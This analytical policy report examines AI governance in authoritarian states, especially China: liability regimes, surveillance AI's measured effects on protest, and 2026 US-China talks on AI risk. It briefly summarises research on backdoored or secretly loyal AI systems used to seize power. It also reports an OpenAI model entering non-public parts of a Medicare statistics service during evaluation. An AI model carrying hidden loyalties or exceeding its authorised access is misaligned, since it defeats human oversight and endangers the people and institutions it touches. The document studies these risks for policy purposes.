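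The Supreme People's Court has already adopted its own open-source exemption. People's Court Daily reports that someone who publishes code modules for free and openly explains their functions and safety risks may escape liability. A developer that released the weights of a dangerous model might try to rely on the exemption, though a court could decide that a whole model is more than a code module.

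### Milk powder and reactors

Chinese victims of a mass accident might never get to use these rules. In 2008 infant formula from Sanlu, a dairy company in Hebei, and from several competitors turned out to contain melamine, an industrial chemical that makes watered-down milk appear richer in protein. By the official count, six babies died and about 300,000 fell ill. Sanlu had told the city government on 2 August, six days before the Beijing Olympics opened. The public recall came on 11 September, after Sanlu's New Zealand shareholder had alerted its own government.

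Criminal courts quickly sentenced Sanlu's chairwoman to life in prison, and the state executed two men who had sold melamine powder or tainted milk. Sanlu went bankrupt. Twenty-two dairy companies paid about 1.1 billion yuan into a government-organised compensation scheme. It offered 200,000 yuan for a death, 30,000 for a serious illness and 2,000 for a milder one, and included a fund for later medical care. State media reported that more than nine in ten families accepted. Courts at first refused to hear lawsuits from families who wanted more, and officials pressed lawyers to drop the cases. Zhao Lianhai, the father of a sick child, organised other parents, and in 2010 a court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison.

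The scheme probably reached more families, and sooner, than lawsuits against a bankrupt company would have. But without open trials, families had little chance to question officials about the delay before the recall or why the state had exempted Sanlu from routine quality inspections. An AI accident would raise similar questions about the regulators who approved the model.

Chinese prosecutors can now sue the makers of unsafe products on the public's behalf. *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (Dai, Li and Yuan, 2026) describes a Guangdong food case in which the court granted all the prosecutors' demands and the defendants paid the State Treasury. Such suits can deter companies even when individual victims cannot afford a lawyer, but the state chooses whom to sue.

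For nuclear accidents, the government set the limits in advance. Under a 2007 State Council document, a nuclear plant operator is liable for up to 300 million yuan per accident and the state provides up to 800 million more, though the State Council may approve a larger sum after an exceptional disaster. The total is about $150 million, roughly what the dairy companies paid. American law provides for about $16 billion. Compensation for the Fukushima accident has exceeded 10 trillion yen, or over $60 billion.

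In return for the cap, victims do not have to prove fault, and the operator has to arrange insurance or some other guarantee. A similar system for AI would give victims some money and give insurers a reason to inspect the laboratories they covered. But it would weaken deterrence. If the developer in the first example could lose no more than $100 million, its safety measure would save it only $1.5 million. China can accept a low cap on reactors partly because regulators approve each plant before construction begins, whereas training an AI model requires no approval.

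### Prison instead of damages

Criminal and administrative penalties could serve many of the purposes of civil liability, and might serve some of them better. A regulator can fine a company or suspend its service before anyone is hurt. Prison also reduces the judgment-proof problem, because an executive who would accept the company's bankruptcy may still fear a life sentence. After Sanlu, Chinese executives had reason to expect that the state might punish them as well as the company.

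The Supreme People's Court promises severe punishment mainly for people who deliberately use AI to commit crimes. It tells judges to handle "innovative" conduct in research and development with caution. A laboratory that took a reckless risk to beat its rivals might plausibly describe its conduct as innovative. Heavy punishment also gives people a reason to hide early warnings, just as it gives Chinese officials a reason to hide early signs of disease outbreaks.

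The more serious objection is that a state will not punish a project it ordered. After Chernobyl, a Soviet court sentenced the plant's director and two senior engineers to ten years each. The state institutes that had designed the flawed reactor escaped prosecution.

China has sometimes done better than this. In July 2011 two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou, killing 40 people. The railway was a state prestige project, and the railway ministry both ran and regulated it. That December a State Council investigation blamed serious design flaws in the signalling equipment and found 54 officials responsible. But millions of people had followed the crash online, which pushed the government towards honesty, and admitting the flaws did not help a foreign rival. If a military AI project had an accident, the public would not be following it, admitting flaws would help a rival, and officials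 could classify the accident as a state secret.

Chinese courts could do little about such a project. Chinese law bars them from hearing suits against acts of state in defence and foreign affairs. In 2017 Zhou Qiang, then China's chief justice, told judges to resist judicial independence, which he called a mistaken Western idea. Chinese courts regularly rule against companies in ordinary cases, so the courts' lack of independence matters mainly when the leadership cares about the result, as it would with a frontier laboratory. American courts also dismiss some cases to protect state secrets and give military contractors special defences, but their judges have secure tenure.

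### A satellite in the snow

A claim by another government avoids this difficulty because it is made against the state itself. On 24 January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet spy satellite with a nuclear reactor on board, fell out of orbit and scattered radioactive debris across northern Canada. Canadian and American teams searched for the debris for months, which cost Canada nearly C$14 million. Canada claimed about C$6 million the following January, a day before the one-year deadline. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million.

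Canada and the Soviet Union had both joined the 1972 Space Liability Convention, which makes a state that launches an object absolutely liable for damage on the ground, so Canada did not need to prove carelessness. The convention covers private launches too, so a government is liable even when a company is at fault. Radar had tracked the satellite, and Moscow acknowledged that it was Soviet. Most of Canada's loss was search and clean-up bills. The settlement was also easy for Moscow to accept because it cost little and did not require the Soviet Union to admit liability. The Soviet Union went on launching reactor-powered satellites until 1988.

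Eight years after Cosmos 954 fell, Chernobyl did far more damage abroad. The Soviet Union paid other countries nothing, and none of them pursued a formal claim.

| | Cosmos 954 | Chernobyl | An AI accident now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty that makes the state pay without proof of fault | Yes | None that bound Moscow | None |
| Evidence of the source | Radar tracking and debris | Fallout | Mostly the developer's own records |
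| Damage abroad | Mainly a clean-up bill | Large losses across Europe | Anywhere from trivial to catastrophic |
| Payment to other countries | C$3 million | None | Unknown |

An AI treaty could copy the space convention by making a state liable for any model trained on its territory. It would need a rule for open weights, because someone in a third country might download a Chinese model, remove its safeguards and cause harm. Evidence would be easier to find if foreign inspectors already had records of training runs. But no treaty could make the damage small enough for a government to pay for it willingly, and a state that refuses is hard to force. In 2025 an American federal court ordered China to pay Missouri about $24 billion for hoarding protective equipment early in the pandemic. China had not defended the case and rejected the judgment.

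Other governments would have a better chance of being paid if the money were already outside the state's control. The 1981 agreement that freed the American hostages in Tehran put $1 billion of Iran's money into an account in the Netherlands. American companies and citizens who won claims against Iran before an international tribunal collected from that account. Iran refilled it for years, and American claimants received more than $2 billion in total. But Iran accepted this when the United States had already frozen about $12 billion of its assets, whereas China would have to deposit money voluntarily. China is very unlikely to agree to a deposit large enough to cover a catastrophe, though a smaller one could pay for an accident on the scale of Cosmos 954.

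## Measured effects of surveillance AI on regime stability

A ruler's willingness to accept a pause depends partly on how much AI protects against enemies at home. Economists and political scientists have measured some of that protection, mostly in China, where police buy a lot of facial recognition technology and the government publishes many of the contracts.

### Police purchases and protest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined three sets of records. A database of news reports recorded 9,267 protests, public demands and political threats in China between 2014 and 2020. Government purchasing records included 28,023 contracts between public security agencies and AI companies. Software registrations showed what 7,837 facial-recognition companies had produced.

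Police bought more facial recognition technology after unrest in their prefecture, an administrative area usually centred on a city. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

The places with the most unrest buy the most surveillance AI, which makes it hard to tell whether the technology works. To get around this, the researchers used the weather, which affects whether people protest but is outside police control. They used a statistical procedure to select, from 18 measures such as rain, thunder and wind, the combinations that best predicted local unrest, especially on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. They then tested whether weather that favoured unrest led to less unrest where the police already had more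 AI.

A one-standard-deviation increase in police AI reduced the effect of protest-friendly weather by about a quarter, and a similar increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras reduced it by more than half. Cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools had no clear effect, which suggests that the reduction came from policing rather than simply from a modern, well-run local government.

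The estimate is imprecise. In the basic version, the 95% confidence interval for AI alone runs from roughly no reduction to a reduction of about half. In average weather, prefectures with more police AI had almost as much unrest as the others. Only the weather was random, since the police chose how much AI to buy. If police forces with more AI were also better at keeping protests out of the news, some of the apparent reduction in unrest may have been underreporting. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors generally allow reports of local unrest, and that the results were similar for more and less sensitive kinds of event.

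The companies also gained. In the two years after its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a company produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half, and about five of them were for commercial customers. These companies were also more likely to start exporting than companies whose first contract in such a prefecture came from another kind of agency. Repression therefore helps to pay for part of China's AI industry and gives those companies a reason to oppose limits on their products. Beraja and colleagues caution that they have not shown that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

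### Arrests in place of welfare

Surveillance can also change how a government deals with its opponents. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) argues that because people in a dictatorship hide their opinions, a ruler cannot tell committed opponents from the mildly discontented. The ruler therefore has to spend on welfare and public services for everyone to keep the discontented from protesting. Once surveillance identifies the committed opponents, arresting them is cheaper than this spending.

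Xu tested this on the Golden Shield, a police project that China introduced in stages. The first stage linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations, so the system alerted local police when a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing. About 40 prefectures had finished this stage by 2005, before the rest. Public security spending in their counties then rose 3.6% to 11.6% more than elsewhere, depending on the statistical method. Welfare spending grew more slowly, leaving these counties about 31 million yuan a year behind the others.

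The second stage added street cameras in about 660 pilot counties. Using a list of 4,531 political detentions between 2006 and 2017, Xu found that the pilot counties each had about 0.1 more detentions a year. The average was 0.13, so the number nearly doubled. The result held when Xu excluded Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where repression is heaviest.

By 2017 the difference had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may have run out of dissidents to arrest, or that dissidents had learned to hide. The first explanation would mean that surveillance had worked and the second that it had stopped working, and the data do not show which is correct. More arrests also do not prove that a regime is safer. But much of this system consisted of databases and identity scanners, so the Chinese state had begun to benefit from digital surveillance well before modern AI.

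### Selling surveillance abroad

Rulers without a domestic AI industry can buy these tools abroad. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021, drawn mostly from company announcements. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, and the United States was second with 215.

Relative to trade in other advanced products, such as those related to robotics and genomics, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American companies showed no such difference. Mature democracies still accounted for about half of China's surveillance AI deals.

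Autocracies and weak democracies bought more surveillance AI from China in years of unrest. Their purchases had not been rising beforehand, and they did not buy more of China's other advanced products in those years. The quality of their elections tended to fall at about the same time. Beraja and colleagues see the purchases as part of a wider effort to consolidate power, so their study is not evidence that the technology itself weakened the elections. The study also does not measure whether the buyers had fewer protests afterwards.

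The trade in surveillance AI reduces what the Gulf monarchies and other states without a frontier developer would lose from a pause in training more capable general models. They could still import tools to monitor their citizens during a pause.

### Why censorship makes AI less useful to censors

The political scientist Eddie Yang argues that repression spoils the data used to train AI. He calls this the "digital dictator's dilemma" in the paper summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). People who fear punishment write fewer critical posts, and censors delete many of those that remain. The training data therefore contain few examples of the dissent that the AI is supposed to find.

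According to Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), Yang tested how censorship and repression affect an AI's accuracy, using 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo and a real company's model for rating how sensitive a post is. The more censorship and repression there had already been, the less accurate the AI was. Its accuracy fell further in a crisis, when people began to say what they really thought and the ruler most needed to know. Yang adds in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that more computing power or data would not be enough to solve the problem.

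Data from freer countries could help, though. The activist Nathan Law notes in an article for the Carnegie Endowment that an authoritarian government could train its censorship systems on posts from X or Facebook. Large language models are trained on text from much of the world, so they may suffer less from this problem than the older systems Yang studied. If so, a censor has more reason to want frontier AI than Yang's results imply.

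The dilemma also matters less for facial recognition, because a camera can identify people who never say what they think. Yang's findings are therefore compatible with those of Beraja and colleagues. AI may help the police contain a protest without giving the leadership much warning of it.

China's 2022 protests fit this pattern. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* recounts how opposition to COVID lockdowns grew for months despite heavy censorship and surveillance, and ended in the "white paper" protests, in which people openly criticised the central leadership. Police later used phone data and cameras to trace some participants. The government abandoned its zero-COVID policy within weeks of the protests.

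Even an accurate system forces a choice between false alarms and missed threats, which *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) calls the "calibration dilemma". Suppose a city of 10 million people contains 1,000 who are planning protests (the numbers are invented). A system that flags 90% of the planners and only 1% of everyone else will flag 900 planners and about 100,000 innocent people. If the police raise the threshold for flagging, so that the system flags half the planners and 0.1% of everyone else, it will still flag about 10,000 innocent people and will miss 500 planners instead of 100. The article predicts that rulers will swing between the two settings, and gives China as its example.

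A ruler may gain from surveillance that works badly as long as people believe it works. *The “Calibration Dilemma”*, a University of Georgia article, calls this the “panopticon bluff”. The bluff can fail suddenly once people discover that they can evade the system with coded language or small changes in behaviour.

*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that AI can also weaken autocracies by feeding rulers' own ideology back to them. In a democracy, people harmed by a faulty system can complain, sue or vote, and journalists can investigate it. An autocracy suppresses much of this feedback, so a leader may take the system's errors for facts. The essay doesn't measure how often this happens, but the mechanism is plausible.

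### What Chinese chatbots refuse to discuss

Language models could make this self-deception worse if officials rely on them for advice. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 political questions to Chinese and American models and reported in 2026 that DeepSeek refused 36% and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused fewer than 3%. When the Chinese models did answer, their answers were shorter and less accurate. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has an interest in such a result, similarly reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated about four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. Developers have since released newer models, so the exact rates may have changed.

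These results suggest that the Party can control what a capable model tells the public, which removes one reason for it to fear the technology. But they don't show that the Party could control a model that had begun to resist its operators, because a chatbot that refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen massacre is doing what its developer trained it to do.

The leadership also doesn't have to use the censored version. In early 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions it had refused, and reported that the model reasoned about as well as before. Chinese ministries could do the same, since the 2023 rules cover only services for the public. Their officials might still hesitate to ask an uncensored model whether a leader's policy was failing, because the question would leave a record.

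### What a ruler would keep during a pause

A pause on frontier training would not affect most of these tools. Training a large facial-recognition network takes roughly 10¹¹ operations per image, or about 10²⁰ FLOP for a billion images. That is a ten-thousandth of the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, and far below the level at which developers would need approval.

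| Use of AI | Does it need new frontier models? | What a pause on frontier training would do |
|---|---|---|
| Identity databases and facial recognition | No | Leave it alone |
| Censoring posts | No, though better language models may help | Slow its improvement |
| Reading officials' messages for signs of disloyalty | Existing models can do some of this | Slow its improvement |
| Replacing censors, investigators and clerks | Probably, for the harder work | Limit how many people it can replace |
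| Replacing police and soldiers | Probably, as well as reliable robots | Delay it |

The inspections might bother a ruler more than the limit on training. A system that analyses video from a whole province would probably be large enough to fall under the draft's rule on monitored facilities, so foreign inspectors could enter police data centres. Beijing could accept an agreement more easily if inspectors could confirm, without seeing whom the police were watching, that such a centre was not training a frontier model.

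Even if a pause did take these tools away, the ruler may personally lose little. Only about a fifth of the leaders in Svolik's data were removed by popular uprisings or public pressure. If AI prevented a quarter of such cases and changed nothing else, it would cut the total risk of overthrow by about 5%, for example from 10% to 9.5%. In the earlier invented example of a ruler tempted to race in secret, honouring the pause would then be the better choice if the chance of losing control were above about 0.6%. This estimate is rough because the figure of a quarter comes from weather-driven local protests, and AI may not prevent the same share of revolutions.

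Insiders removed about two-thirds of ousted authoritarian leaders. The studies of surveillance in China could not have detected any effect on this threat, because they compare prefectures or counties under the same national leadership, and anything that changed the risk of a coup in Beijing would have affected them all. Xu suggests that surveillance lowers the risk of a military takeover, because a ruler who stops protests early depends less on troops, but leaves this to future research. The regime also survived throughout the periods studied, so the studies include no case in which surveillance failed to prevent a collapse. The periods are also too short to show whether surveillance helps a regime last for generations.

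### Replacing the people who carry out orders

A regime that watches everyone still needs people to act on what it learns. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and nearly twice as many informers. When some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig that October, the security forces did not intervene, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. Better surveillance would not have helped the regime much, because it already knew about the marches.

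The political scientist Rory Truex, in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships*, quotes an argument that AI could end autocracies' dependence on people to carry out orders. Many people will refuse to do certain things, but an AI police force might do them all. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues, 2025) lists the lack of a "human in the loop" among the features of current surveillance and censorship systems that strengthen authoritarian power.

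So far, surveillance AI has replaced some people and made others more important. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police forces that bought facial recognition hired fewer officers a year later, but a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. The software could match a face to a name, but people still had to interpret the match and make the arrest.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, could do much more of this work. They could read a suspect's messages, assemble a case and order the arrest. Censors and clerks would be easier to replace than riot police, because their work is already on computers. If agents halved the threat from insiders, they would cut the total risk of overthrow by about a third, from 10% to 6.6% in the invented example. The ruler would then honour a pause only if the chance of losing control was above about 3.6%, six times the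 figure for facial recognition. The halving is a guess, because no study has yet measured how agents affect a ruler's security.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, is the main analysis of how AI could help someone seize power. It points out that anyone seizing power has always needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that sufficiently capable AI could make this unnecessary. It describes three dangers. A head of state could deploy AI systems loyal only to the person in charge. Someone involved in building a system could give it a secret loyalty that survives testing. Or a few people could have exclusive access to a model far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking.

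The report is mostly about democracies, but an autocrat would want the openly loyal system and see the other two as new ways to be overthrown. A ruler could never be sure that the engineers who built the AI police had not kept a way to command them. If copies of one model replaced a thousand officers, each of whom might disobey, a single hidden instruction could turn all the copies against the ruler at once. In China, the people best placed to give such an instruction would work in a handful of laboratories and security agencies, which the leadership would have to watch as closely as it watches the army.

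Agents therefore weaken the distinction between control-enhancing AI and frontier AI, and they give a ruler more to lose from a pause. But the ruler still has reason to fear losing control of them. Facial recognition offers protection with almost no such risk, because it cannot act on its own. A system that could run a police force without people would be much harder to stop if it began to pursue a different goal, and the officers who might have stopped it would be gone. A cautious ruler could give agents the paperwork and keep human commanders over anyone with a weapon. Models not much more capable than today's may be enough for that, in which case this ruler would lose less from a pause than one who hoped to replace people altogether.

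The purchasing records don't show which of these rulers Xi Jinping resembles. In the main Chinese study, prefecture governments signed the contracts, and their police had local protests to worry about. A national leader could approve of all these purchases and still fear an AI that needed no police officers.

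## What authoritarian governments have said and signed on AI risk

Xi Jinping has said publicly that governments must prevent AI from escaping human control. He may believe it, but a leader who did not might say the same thing, hoping rivals would slow down. His words are evidence of a real interest in restraint only if an insincere leader would have been less likely to say them.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

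A statement is cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and it binds nobody. A costly signal is an action that a sincere government is willing to take but an insincere one would rather avoid. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government gains 2 if it convinces its rival that it fears losing control of AI. It loses nothing by giving a speech about the danger, so sincere and insincere governments both give one. A sincere government might lose 1 in secrets by opening a large data centre to foreign inspectors. An insincere one might lose 4, because the inspectors could also find the project it meant to hide, so only the sincere government would let them in.

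An analyst might start out thinking there is a 40% chance that Beijing is sincere. If every sincere government and 90% of insincere ones would give the speech, hearing it should raise that estimate to only about 43%. If 70% of sincere governments and 10% of insincere ones would admit inspectors, Beijing's agreement to admit them should raise the estimate from 40% to about 82%, and its refusal should lower it to about 18%.

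In 1997 Fearon described two ways a government can make a signal credible. It can give something up immediately, for instance by abandoning an expensive training run, or it can tie its hands by arranging to suffer later if it breaks its word. Because Xi doesn't face the voters who sometimes punish democratic leaders for broken promises, he would have to create the penalty himself, perhaps by moving China's largest computing clusters into monitored facilities.

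An action that sets back a country's own AI development proves little about its government's concern over AI risk if the government had another reason to take it. Chinese regulators have stopped the country's laboratories from buying some Nvidia chips, which must slow those laboratories down. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Julian Gewirtz, who was senior director for China on President Biden's National Security Council, attributes this to worries about depending on the United States. A government with those worries might have blocked the purchases even if it had no fear of runaway AI.

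A government's statements are more believable when it has no reason to lie, but an AI race gives both sides a reason to. Even in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, a state that intends to race does better if its rival holds back. A state therefore has a reason to promise restraint whether or not it intends to keep the promise.

### From the stop button to Xi's speech in Shanghai

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the research group behind the strict draft treaty on superintelligence, collects the main Chinese statements. MIRI chose them to show that Beijing is willing to negotiate, so they are not a fair sample of what Chinese leaders say about AI.

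On 18 July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must keep "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". The council was holding its first debate on AI and every member spoke, so the speech can be explained without Musk's arrival in Beijing seven weeks earlier, although the timing fits Tegmark's anecdote.

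That October the Foreign Ministry proposed talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. In November China, the United States and other governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, agreeing that many AI risks call for international cooperation. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that reckless competition would lead to a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious danger that people ignore. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang asked for a global framework as soon as possible. On 17 July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

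The message changed little in three years, but the speakers became more senior. Their seniority matters in China because officials treat the leader's speeches as guidance. A regulator who wants to test models for loss of control can now quote Xi, and it would be a little awkward for Xi to punish an official for following his speech. His speech is therefore slightly better evidence than the ambassador's. But Xi could still overrule the regulator, and no Chinese rule yet requires such a test.

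Several of the most alarming statements in the memo come from scientists. Andrew Yao, a leader of China's AI safety institute, has called for attention to existential risks, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction. These scientists can influence the government but cannot commit it to anything.

Chinese officials may not have made up their minds about AI risk. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told ChinaTalk that he had asked people involved in China's second AI safety framework, released in September 2025, what its warnings meant. They replied that safety was on the agenda but that they did not yet know what they thought about it. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company restricted access to it. Some of Sheehan's contacts said Chinese officials saw Mythos as one more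 cyber problem, while others said it had shaken the officials.

Sheehan also suspects that Chinese officials worry less than American ones about foreign terrorists misusing AI, because the foreign threat they have in mind is the United States. Gewirtz disagreed, saying that the Party under Xi plans for catastrophe more than any other regime he can think of. But if the Party expects the worst from the United States, it may conclude that it needs more capable AI.

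### Safety and the dispute over chips

The Chinese state promotes AI at least as energetically as it warns about it. According to Sheehan, it is handling AI as it handled the internet, first controlling what the technology lets people say, then using it for economic growth, and only later dealing with the wider side effects. The growth campaign, called AI Plus, aims to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and other industries. The State Council's 2025 plan for the campaign sets a target for AI agents and smart devices to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030.

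Beijing also links safety talks to American controls on chip exports. Gewirtz recalls that Beijing responded coldly to the Biden administration's first proposals for such talks, partly because it resented the controls, and later agreed because it saw little downside. Critics of engagement, whose view appears in ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026), expect China to use the talks as a pretext to complain about chips. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) concluded in May that Beijing hoped to prevent new tariffs and export controls. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September.

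A government can fear AI and want more chips at the same time, especially if it thinks a rival will build dangerous systems anyway. But a government that feared losing control above all would at least offer to trade chips for limits on both sides. Beijing has made no such offer in public. It also objects to measures that could keep it from catching up, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026).

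Chinese experts propose narrower exchanges. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* quotes Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who favours sharing incident reports and methods for testing models. Cai adds that China would not accept a compliance system designed by the United States alone. This condition is reasonable, since Washington would not accept a system designed by China alone.

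In July 2026 China launched its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. According to Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, some people in Washington saw it as an answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates chip supply chains. Pakistan, a founding member of the Chinese organisation, told the Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". The organisation attracts members by promising to share AI, so states are unlikely to negotiate a halt there.

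### Geneva and the nuclear statement

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. Foreign Ministry officials, not technical experts, led the Chinese delegation, and the talks made little progress, as ChinaFile notes. The two governments never held a second round. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. AI Safety in China counts this agreement as a result of the Geneva talks.

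The nuclear statement required little of either leader. No ruler wants a machine to start a nuclear war without human approval, so each would probably keep this promise whatever the other did. The statement also leaves both countries free to use AI in the systems that detect attacks and carry orders. If a president launched missiles because an AI had wrongly reported an attack, a human would still have controlled the decision. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considers a total ban on AI in these systems unrealistic and suggests agreeing on red lines instead.

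China has been reluctant to go further in larger groups. At a meeting in Seoul in September 2024, about sixty governments, including the United States, endorsed a non-binding blueprint for military AI, but China did not. When governments met again in Spain in February 2026, neither China nor the United States signed the declaration.

The Trump administration at first had no interest in resuming the talks. Gewirtz recalls Vice President JD Vance and other senior officials mocking the idea of AI safety. Mythos changed some of their minds, and an executive order then introduced a voluntary thirty-day review of new models before release.

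### Beijing in May

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described planned talks on AI as one of the visit's three main achievements and said they would aim to keep powerful models from non-state actors. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman confirmed on 19 May that the presidents had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments. The spokesman gave no agenda and did not mention non-state actors. Bessent expected the talks to begin in four to eight weeks, but they took four months to begin.

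Accounts of the visit differed on other subjects too. The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed that Iran must not have a nuclear weapon and that North Korea should give up its nuclear weapons. Chinese statements affirmed neither point, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026). An American report of what Xi agreed to is therefore weak evidence until the Chinese government confirms it.

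### Washington in September

Bessent met China's Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Four days later, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China wanted the same, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). He received Xi at the White House later that day, and Xi, standing beside him, said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

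Afterwards, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a further dialogue in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. The Chinese statement was one page long and gave few details. According to China's official summary of the leaders' talks, Xi also offered to work with the United States against the misuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). This offer was closer to what Bessent had wanted in May. But *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the leaders made no formal AI agreement.

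China announced the talks as a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", while the White House called them a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The White House said the leaders had chosen "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, to replace "artificial intelligence", according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

### What the incident channel lacks

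The incident channel is the most useful thing the two governments have agreed on, and both have confirmed it. Sun points out that it does not require them to trust each other first, only to admit that both are vulnerable. If an AI system in one country broke into a power company in the other by accident, a quick call might prevent retaliation. But a government that had attacked on purpose would also have reason to call it an accident, so the channel would work better if the two sides agreed in advance what evidence, such as system logs, should accompany an alert.

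EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. Beijing and Washington could judge the same incident differently. In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a statistics service run by Australia's Medicare system. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If a Chinese model did the same to an American agency, Beijing might consider it too trivial to report while Washington considered it espionage.

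Companies would usually know about an incident before their governments do, but the public plans give companies no role. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore considers this a serious omission. He also doubts that the governments will use the channel effectively. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the Pentagon.

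Beijing would have more reason to report some incidents than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reporting an accident does Beijing 2 units of harm through embarrassment, and that hiding one does 6 if Washington finds out. Beijing will report only if the chance of discovery is above one in three. If Washington might mistake the accident for an attack and retaliate, the harm from hiding it could rise to 20, and Beijing will report once the chance is above one in ten. Like the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, a channel without inspections is therefore most likely to carry news that outsiders would have discovered anyway. If Beijing reported an accident that nobody abroad had noticed, it would be accepting embarrassment it could probably have avoided, which would be much better evidence of its willingness to cooperate than the agreement to set up the channel.

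### Shenzhen in November

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two governments to use the next round to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China had not listed this among the subjects of the dialogue. The exchange would be worthwhile because Chinese laboratories, Sheehan thinks, are far behind American ones in testing for the gravest risks. Sheehan would share only fairly general information, since knowing how to test for a dangerous ability can help a developer build it.

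Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. Bessent announced the main result the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said at one point that the leaders had agreed humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and at another that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second promise is much narrower, and would let an AI-guided drone choose its own targets once a general had approved the campaign.

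In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should guard against the risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account does not mention military decisions, the incident channel or the exchange of testing methods. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that by 28 November neither side had explained how the military pledge would work.

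Trump's account was even vaguer. He told NBC that he and Xi thought guardrails were a good thing, at least at a minimal level. Asked what that meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, as B.T.'s *Trump* (2026) reports. At the same talks he warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

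| Subject | American account | Chinese account | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Agreed in May, with another round due in November | Confirmed in May and September | A published agenda |
| Incident channel | Agreed in September | Confirmed in September, with little detail | Staffing, a threshold for reporting and a procedure after an alert |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent expects it | Not listed | Chinese confirmation |
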